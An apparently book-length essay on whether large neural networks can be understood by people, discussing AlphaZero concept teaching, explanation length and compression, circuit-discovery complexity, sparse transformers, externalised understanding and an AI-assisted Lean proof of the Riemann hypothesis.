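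They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the others, and compared the results with training on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the concept's direction more accurately from activation patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

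Schut and colleagues chose the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, because the concepts were more likely to be just within their reach. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for those concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

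| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes a black pawn to advance, and then brings it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and several moves later White can give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two afterwards.

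Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, but the number of concepts that improved is weaker evidence. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves, although the researchers think that players this strong already do so.

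It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the puzzles that illustrate a concept have in common for AlphaZero. On Hills's account, a player who finds the right move in a new position has one of the abilities involved in understanding, but may lack the ability to explain the idea to someone else.

The study is therefore modest evidence that some of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable. It doesn't show how many are alien, because the filters were designed to keep concepts that a student could learn from examples. The rejected candidates don't show this either, since many may have been familiar or have applied to only one position.

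### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. They also expect useful words to be neither too specific, like a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, nor too general, like "thing", which conveys almost nothing.

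Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. The training data are prompts containing the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

Researchers taught Gemma, a Google language model, a new word for variety. Without this word, the model nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

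That word conveyed a human concept to the model. To convey a concept from the model to people, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the best and worst answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote effusive prose under the first instruction and refused under the second. People can learn from this that Gemma favours rich language and gives refusals low marks. But ordinary English can express both preferences, so the experiment did not uncover a concept that people lacked.

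Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be very long, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. If so, new words mainly save effort. But Hewitt and colleagues also predict that people will never be able to reason about adversarial examples, in which a tiny, apparently meaningless change to the input drastically changes the output. These two claims are compatible only if some descriptions are too long or too strange for anyone to reason with, which they do not establish.

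*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training a new word that makes a version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They call such a word a "machine-only synonym" because it affects the model in a way people would not expect. The concept of a one-sentence answer is familiar, but a person could memorise its connection with "lack" and use it to control the model without understanding why it works.

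### Many mechanisms at once

Even if every concept in a network were familiar, the network might combine them in unfamiliar ways. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that computes its last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. To say which sport Michael Jordan plays, it combines a pathway that favours sports in general with one that favours basketball.

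Some of these mechanisms are much better than others, but the better ones do not always determine the model's output. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a good mechanism inside a model does not justify trusting the model as we would trust a person who reasons from a few general principles. They note that people use shortcuts too, but say people can override them.

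This is an argument about trust more than about whether understanding is possible. Researchers worked out how Claude adds numbers by combining two familiar ideas, the approximate size of the sum and its last digit. Evidence also suggests that researchers can partly sort the mixture. Merullo and colleagues measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. The error rises more for weights that many kinds of input rely on than for weights that matter only in special cases. Removing the special-case weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact. So the mixture makes understanding laborious. If no simpler principle lies behind the full list of mechanisms, it is unclear whether anyone could use such a long list.

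### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that neural networks often understand properties of their subjects, but in a way that falls short of the scientific ideal. On his account, a system understands a property of a subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is reliably connected to the subject and supports good predictions. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, a network's variables tend not to match the natural variables of its subject, the network does not explicitly reduce the subject to more basic principles, and its knowledge consists largely of fragments that each work locally.

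He illustrates how networks represent things with a small network of about 700 parameters. He trained it on 262,144 points to reproduce a landscape with a central peak and a crater, which he had defined by a short formula of cosines and exponentials. Because the network's units compute max(z, 0), its version consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges. The two landscapes look alike, but the network contains no cosines or exponentials and computes only a weighted sum of its inputs within each piece.

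Anyone who knows school algebra can understand a single piece. Listing them all would be tedious, but it would not require an alien concept. The pieces also don't rule out a more unified description, since the networks that do modular addition use max(z, 0) units too, and researchers still found circles in them. But mathematicians already had a theory of addition. When scientists have no such theory of their subject, they may be unable to tell whether a network's pieces share a principle that nobody has found yet or share none. Freeborn presents his hypothesis as a general tendency and says that language models need separate treatment.

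### Categories that researchers bring with them

Pafla and colleagues argue that explanations of language models face a practical limit and an "ontological" one, which concerns how we divide the world into things and categories. The practical limit is that current methods take a lot of expert labour, which better tools could reduce, and cover only some of a model's behaviour.

The ontological limit could be more serious. Earlier AI researchers struggled to write down all the categories a system would need. Neural networks avoid this problem by working with thousands of activations at once, without committing to a fixed set of categories. When researchers label a group of these activations "Texas", they reintroduce their own categories. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses the term "inscription error" for mistaking such categories for the model's.

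Researchers do risk imposing their own categories on a network, but the Othello research shows that they can't impose any category they like. The researchers expected to find directions for "black" and "white", but their linear probes failed. Such tests can expose some mistakes, but several sets of labels can sometimes pass them, as Méloux and colleagues showed when they found thousands of explanations for one small network.

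Pafla and colleagues also think that looking inside a model is the wrong way to explain it to its users. They imagine a clinic that sends patients with chest pain straight to a heart specialist if they score 2 or more points. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 if the pain clearly has another cause. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and all the staff can see why the decision changed. When the staff ask a chatbot how the same test result would affect its advice, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

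Pafla and colleagues limit this criticism to everyday use of chatbots, and suggest that larger models could become explainable to their users if they had intermediate steps people could inspect and edit. The clinic's staff need an answer they can act on while the patient waits. The example doesn't show whether researchers with months to study the chatbot could understand its advice.

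## The argument that large networks are beyond human understanding

Even if every concept in a network were familiar, an explanation of the network might be too long for anyone to learn. This worry leads to an argument with three premises:

1. To understand a network, a person has to grasp an explanation of it.
2. A person can grasp only a short explanation.
3. No short explanation is faithful to a large network.

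If all three premises are true, nobody can understand a large network. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, come close to this argument. They point out that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that people can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. They doubt that anyone could describe a model's behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

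Khalifa, Strevens and de Regt would all accept that understanding requires an explanation, though they disagree about what it takes to grasp one. "Understanding a network" could mean knowing why it gave one answer, how it does one kind of task, or how it does everything it can do. Kelp thinks people understand something if they know enough about it for the task they are doing. If so, the argument is a problem only for tasks that require knowing a great deal about the network.

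The claim that people can grasp only short explanations is much too strong if "short" means a paragraph. A biologist who understands cell division learned about it over several years and thinks about one part at a time. Specialists could similarly learn an explanation of a network that was as long as a few textbooks. There must be some upper limit to the length they could learn, though, so the argument depends mostly on how long a faithful explanation would have to be.

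### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation, which he calls a kernel.

He remembers a student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. An experienced logician remembers the rules of the system and the general strategy of the proof, and can work out the rest.

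Wilkenfeld measures compression by adding the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the information still needed to recover the data. Suppose a sequence of a million digits alternates between 0 and 1. The rule and the first digit are enough to reproduce it. If 1,000 of the digits break the pattern, we also need a list of exceptions. Each position takes about 20 bits to specify, so the list is about 20,000 bits long, a fiftieth of the original million.

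For the nine-parameter network, the kernel is the sentence about counting. Wilkenfeld counts only compressed descriptions that people can use, which rules out a zip file. *Compressing Graphs* combines his idea with the view that understanding involves seeing how things fit together, and proposes that what we understand has the form of a compressible graph. A person might then keep a simplified graph of a network in mind and expand one part at a time.

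Because Wilkenfeld's account is comparative, it sets no description length beyond which understanding becomes impossible. A researcher understands a network better than she did last year if she can work out more about it from an equally short description. On this account, the argument would show at most that people can understand only a little of a large network.

### How much a network can store

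In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models can hold. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As they added more data, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

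Seven billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, would hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. A book of 100,000 words takes up roughly 600 kilobytes as plain text, so 3 gigabytes is about 5,000 books. Reading them at one a week would take nearly a century.

Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so this estimate assumes that capacity per parameter stays the same in models a thousand times larger. It also estimates how much a model could memorise, not how long an explanation has to be. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about one bit per 500 tokens, so it cannot have memorised most of its training data. When they trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised it until they were full and then began to learn general patterns.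 An explanation can use those patterns to describe many outputs at once.

### Understanding an encyclopedia

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random phone numbers of ten digits each. Nobody can describe all of them in a paragraph, since random digits have no pattern. But one sentence may explain how the network answers: it finds the entry for a name and outputs the number stored there. In the same way, people can understand how an encyclopedia works without memorising it, by knowing that its articles are in alphabetical order and that cross-references link them.

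Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that if a short explanation of a model were possible, engineers could probably replace the model with something far simpler. That would follow if we could derive every output from the explanation. But a paragraph about how an encyclopedia works can be correct and useful even though it can't replace the encyclopedia.

The comparison with an encyclopedia depends on a network's methods being few and separate from its facts. Merullo and colleagues' experiments with removing weights suggest that the two are partly separate. But if Beckmann and Queloz are right that language models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms, describing the methods alone could take many books.

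Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compression loses edge cases. They think much of a model's complexity is there to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise there. In the alternating-digits example, someone who knows only the rule gets 999,000 of the million digits right but doesn't know where the exceptions are. This matters a great deal to an engineer who has to rule out a dangerous output, but less to a linguist who wants to know how a model usually forms plurals.

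### Understanding the training instead

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, a co-author of the microprocessor study, proposed instead understanding a network through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and its learning rule, all of which are short enough for a person to grasp. They noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights.

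However, *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that researchers fail to predict many of these models' abilities from the architecture, objective and training data alone. A person can know exactly how engineers trained a model and still not know how it does arithmetic. Knowledge of the training would not pass de Regt's test for an intelligible theory of what the model does.

The description is also short partly because it omits the data. The same 100 lines of code can produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the training images. A description that determined the finished network would have to include the whole training set and the random starting parameters, and for a language model it would be far longer than 5,000 books.

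A general theory of deep learning could make the proposal work if it showed which properties of the data lead to which mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues' theory of modular addition does something like this on a small scale by predicting, before training, roughly how many frequencies a network will need. Barez and colleagues treat the study of how models learn, or "developmental interpretability", as one of six orientations in the field. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts a language model's mechanisms in this way.

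### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation might exist but be very hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks like the nine-parameter one but of any size. In one version, a researcher has a network, an input and a size limit, and wants to find a set of units, no larger than the limit, that by themselves produce the network's output on that input.

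Finding the smallest circuit by testing every set of units is impractical even in a network with 100 units, which has about 10³⁰ possible sets. A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem stays hard even in shallow networks, and accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size doesn't make it easy. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for several related tasks, such as finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output.

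Checking a proposed circuit is easy if it has to match the network on only one input, since we can run it. If it has to match on every possible input, even checking it can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding such a circuit belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. Adolfi's team thinks this difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail on other inputs.

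Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier task that is still useful. The task is to find a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit it cannot do without. We can do this by switching off units one at a time until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units. A popular automated method removes components in much the same way, and the researchers suggest that this is why it often gives interesting results but not the smallest circuits.

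These hardness results are about the worst case, meaning that no efficient method works for every network, including networks nobody would train. Engineers routinely solve large practical cases of some NP-hard problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input version into a form that existing programs handle fairly well. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues this line of work by seeking automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees.

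The results are about how long a computer needs to find a circuit. They do not show that large networks lack short explanations, or that people could not understand one once someone found it.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the connection between understanding and length experimentally. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

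The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the inputs are 10, 12, 50 and 51, for example, about 77% of the attention goes to 51 and nearly all the rest to 50, so the model outputs 51.

They then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given model. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The table compares three of these kinds of proof, with the guaranteed minimum accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

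| How the proof treats the model | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As a black box, by testing all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| As separate paths for attending, copying and passing on the last number | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| As above, but also using the way attention grows with the size of a number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the model's parts fit together made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered its guarantee by less than five percentage points. The guarantee fell much further for the shortest proof in the table because that proof relied on simplifications that were not quite true of the models. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted the simplified description better. Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs require and provide understanding, and that a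 stronger guarantee indicates a more faithful understanding.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose a simplification introduces ten errors of 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1, unless it shows that this cannot happen. In the transformers, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors do not accumulate.

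If they are right, large networks may have no short proofs but could still have short explanations. A person doing one operation per second would need more than three weeks without a break to carry out two million operations, but could learn in a minute that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. This explanation is accurate in nearly every case, even though the short proofs guarantee much lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates. ARC, which funded the study, set a standard of this kind for the *AlgZoo* networks.

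### Processes without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. If a language model's computation were irreducible, no explanation would let anyone predict its exact output with much less work than running the model.

Nobody has shown that language models in general are irreducible, and not every output is, since most people can predict how a model will complete "The capital of France is". Irreducibility also concerns exact outcomes, and physicists have shown that some irreducible processes become predictable when we ask only about their large-scale features. We might therefore understand why a model refuses one kind of request and accepts another, even if we can't predict its exact words.

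### The dispute over complete understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should concentrate on large-scale features, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced almost nothing useful in more than a decade. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components involved in one task. These components explained the model's performance less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

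Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units and changes those patterns to control a model. They support this approach by noting that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and lower levels are no more real than higher ones. A pattern across thousands of units can be part of a mechanism if it affects the output in a definite way. If so, the two sides agree that large-scale patterns matter and disagree mainly about how much of the finer detail is worth looking for.

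Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful interventions. Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence counts mostly against the ambitious programme. Their examples show that several methods fell short of expectations, but past failures cannot show that every future method will fail.

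### Networks with few connections

The best recent evidence for the ambitious programme comes from networks that researchers trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

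Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

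One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates which kind it is. An attention component later uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to predict the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, and so does one among 10, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even with the rest of the network restored. Ordinary models of similar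 ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is a good sign that the researchers understood the circuit, because they used their explanation to discover a failure they had not known about.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. At that rate, one researcher would need about 40 working years to interpret 10,000 circuits. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two models' activations, but they describe the results as preliminary.

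Circuits for chosen tasks also do not explain what the rest of a network does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short descriptions of those places. For example, setting one weight to zero changed predictions mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

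To test a description, the researchers kept the weight only where the description applied and removed it everywhere else. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage caused by removing the weight completely. Keeping the weight only where the description did not apply could undo at most 25%. A description could cover no more than half of the text, and it had to work reliably on text that had not been used to write it.

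| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes a difference, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Even if every weight could be described reliably, the result would be tens of thousands of separate descriptions. Each could be short and clear, but the full list would be far too long to remember.

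### Opaque by nature or opaque so far?

If a network's relevant elements are its individual operations, every large network is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to a person working alone. The same is true of the facts a network has memorised if they would fill anywhere near 5,000 books. No future discovery will change this, because the opacity results from limits on how long people live and how much they can remember.

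Whether a network's methods are also essentially opaque depends on how short a usable explanation of them could be, which nobody knows. As Morris and colleagues mention, no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of a piece of data, so researchers who fail to find a shorter account of a language model cannot conclude that none exists. We can be confident that a network that has memorized random strings has no short complete description, but a language model also learns patterns, and someone may yet find a simpler way to describe them.

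The argument is therefore strongest against the hope that one person could know everything a large network does, and does not establish that people can never understand how such networks work. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that most of a large network's methods are opaque so far. Specialists could learn a full account of these methods if it were as long as a few textbooks, but if it were as long as a library, no individual could learn all of it, even if every page were easy to understand.

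## Understanding held partly in tools

Externalised understanding is understanding that a person has only together with a tool, a record or other people. For example, people who know how to find and use the books in a library can answer questions they could never answer from memory. A very long explanation of a network might work in the same way. If this is real understanding, an explanation could be far longer than a few textbooks and still be useful to us, but if it is only access to answers, a longer explanation just gives us more to look up.

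### Otto's notebook and Barbara's sketches

Most people can't multiply 567 by 843 in their heads. With pen and paper, they can work out 567 × 3 = 1,701, 567 × 40 = 22,680 and 567 × 800 = 453,600, then add these to get 477,981. Each step is easy, and the paper holds the earlier results. Some philosophers conclude that the paper is part of the thinking.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar view in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes facts in a notebook that he always carries. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. On their account, the person must have the tool reliably at hand, use it routinely, get information from it easily, and accept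 that information automatically.

In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon extends this idea from belief to understanding. In Toon's example, Tom asks Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, about Dutch roll, a combined swaying and rolling motion of planes in turbulence. Barbara remembers the relevant principles, but she can see how they produce the motion only by writing down equations and sketching the plane at successive moments. With paper, she can also say what would happen if the wings were swept back. Toon thinks we would not hesitate to say that she understands Dutch roll. Tom does not understand it merely because he has the web address of a course that explains it.

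One objection is that Barbara may just be following a routine. Toon replies that someone blindly following a routine could not deal with a new question about swept-back wings. The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that thinking depends heavily on tools but places the thinking itself inside the head. Toon prefers the more radical view that tools can be part of the thinking, but points out that on either view we would miss much of Barbara's understanding if we studied only her head. The tests below do not depend on which view is right, because both are compatible with the same facts about what she can do with and without paper.

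Automatic acceptance makes Otto's notebook more like a memory, but it is a poor condition for scientific tools, because a researcher who automatically accepted a tool's account of a network would not notice when the account was wrong.

### Understanding shared among people

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. A person who can make more of these inferences, and more precise ones, understands more. We judge this ability by what people can observably do, so the definition allows them to do it with aids. They treat scientific models as physical objects that help people keep track of their inferences, and they distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else.

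In their view, scientific understanding properly belongs to a community and consists of its collective ability to reason about things and manipulate them. A well-known example from mathematics is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof fills thousands of pages written by many people, and no one mathematician can fully absorb it.

Research on a large network could divide the work in the same way, but a group may not understand a network even if its members understand all the parts. Suppose 40 specialists each know one circuit of a language model. Perhaps none of them can say what happens when two of the circuits promote different answers. A test of collective understanding therefore has to include questions that require members to combine what they know.

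### Three ways to rely on a tool

We can call it aided grasp when a tool helps a person grasp an explanation that they can then use without the tool. For example, a drawing of a clock face can teach someone how a network adds on a circle. In joint understanding, a person and a tool can together answer questions that neither can answer alone, as with Barbara and her paper. In mere acceptance, a person believes and repeats what a tool reports. Toon describes a pupil who takes the teacher's word that each step of a proof follows from the last, but does not understand the steps.

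We can tell these apart by asking new what-if questions under different conditions. The table illustrates possible results with invented scores out of 20 for questions about one network.

| | Person alone, after using the tool | Tool alone | Person and tool together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided grasp | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| Joint understanding | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Mere acceptance | 4 | 16 | 16 |

We have to test the tool alone to separate joint understanding from mere acceptance. Comparing people's scores with and without the tool is not enough, because the scores rise from 4 to 16 in both cases. Toon's example does not need this extra test because a sheet of paper, unlike a language model, can't answer questions.

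The network itself is an extreme case of such a tool. Anyone with a copy can answer a what-if question by making the change and running the network, but then the answer comes entirely from the network. Beisbart asks whether running a model again could be part of a combined system's reasoning. This case suggests that it can be, if the person chooses which runs to make and draws conclusions that don't follow from any single run.

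Another test is to change a few of the tool's reports so that they conflict with the rest. Someone who merely accepts the reports will repeat the false ones, but someone who understands the network with the tool's help should catch at least some of them.

Barman and colleagues apply one standard to people and machines, so if a tool scored as high as 16 on its own, they would have to say that the tool understood the network to some degree but the person who repeated its answers did not.

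### A proof that came before its explanation

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody understood the proof, which consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

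A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the formal statement of the hypothesis, and that the proof was valid, all of which computers could check. People had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short, and experts had already examined it.

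Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read it. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics when he released the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge chose not to release a prose version, which is about 60,000 pages long.

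Hours before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could be fully certain the proof was correct or reasonably claim to understand it. The certification answered the first objection but not the second.

Explanations began to appear within days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis mainly from an inequality about sums over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can follow how the inequality leads to the result, but for now they must rely on the Lean proof for much of the rest.

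On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. They also posted a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, that is meant to be more readable.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code. In outline, the proof shows that a certain sum over the primes up to x cannot grow much faster than √x. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would make the sum grow faster than that, so no such zero exists, and a symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side.

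Someone who has followed this outline can answer some what-if questions. They can work out, for example, that if the proof had shown only that the sum grows no faster than x to the power 0.6, the same reasoning would rule out only zeros with real part above 0.6. But they cannot learn from the outline why the sum stays within the stronger limit, which is the hardest part of the proof. They have an aided grasp of one part of the argument and accept the rest on excellent evidence.

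Two months earlier, 25 Fields medallists had described this gap in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than people can do this work.

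Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. He gives the classification of finite simple groups as an example, and thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. Nguyen and the medallists agree that understanding is the goal and that it may take much more work after a proof is produced, but they disagree about whether producing proofs with AI endangers that work.

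De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have had a special status because a person can, in principle, check one without taking anyone's word for it. A computer can check a formal proof even if nobody finds it intelligible. Mathematicians still lack a proof they can understand, but "empty" goes too far, because they now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and can start the search for a simpler argument from a correct one.

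The comparison with neural networks is limited because a computer can check any proof of the Riemann hypothesis against an exact statement, while a claim such as "this feature represents Texas" has no agreed formal statement. Still, the Riemann hypothesis, like the four-colour theorem before it, shows that better checking does not automatically bring understanding.

### Language models that label and investigate

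In much of the early work on the insides of neural networks, researchers examined individual units by hand and described what they found. Barez and colleagues now count automated interpretability, in which AI systems do some of this work, as one of the field's main orientations.

One common method uses a language model to label units or features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pieces of text marked with the activations of one unit in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the unit responded to, then used only that description to predict the unit's activations on text. The description's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Only about one in 300 units (just over 1,000 of 307,200) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

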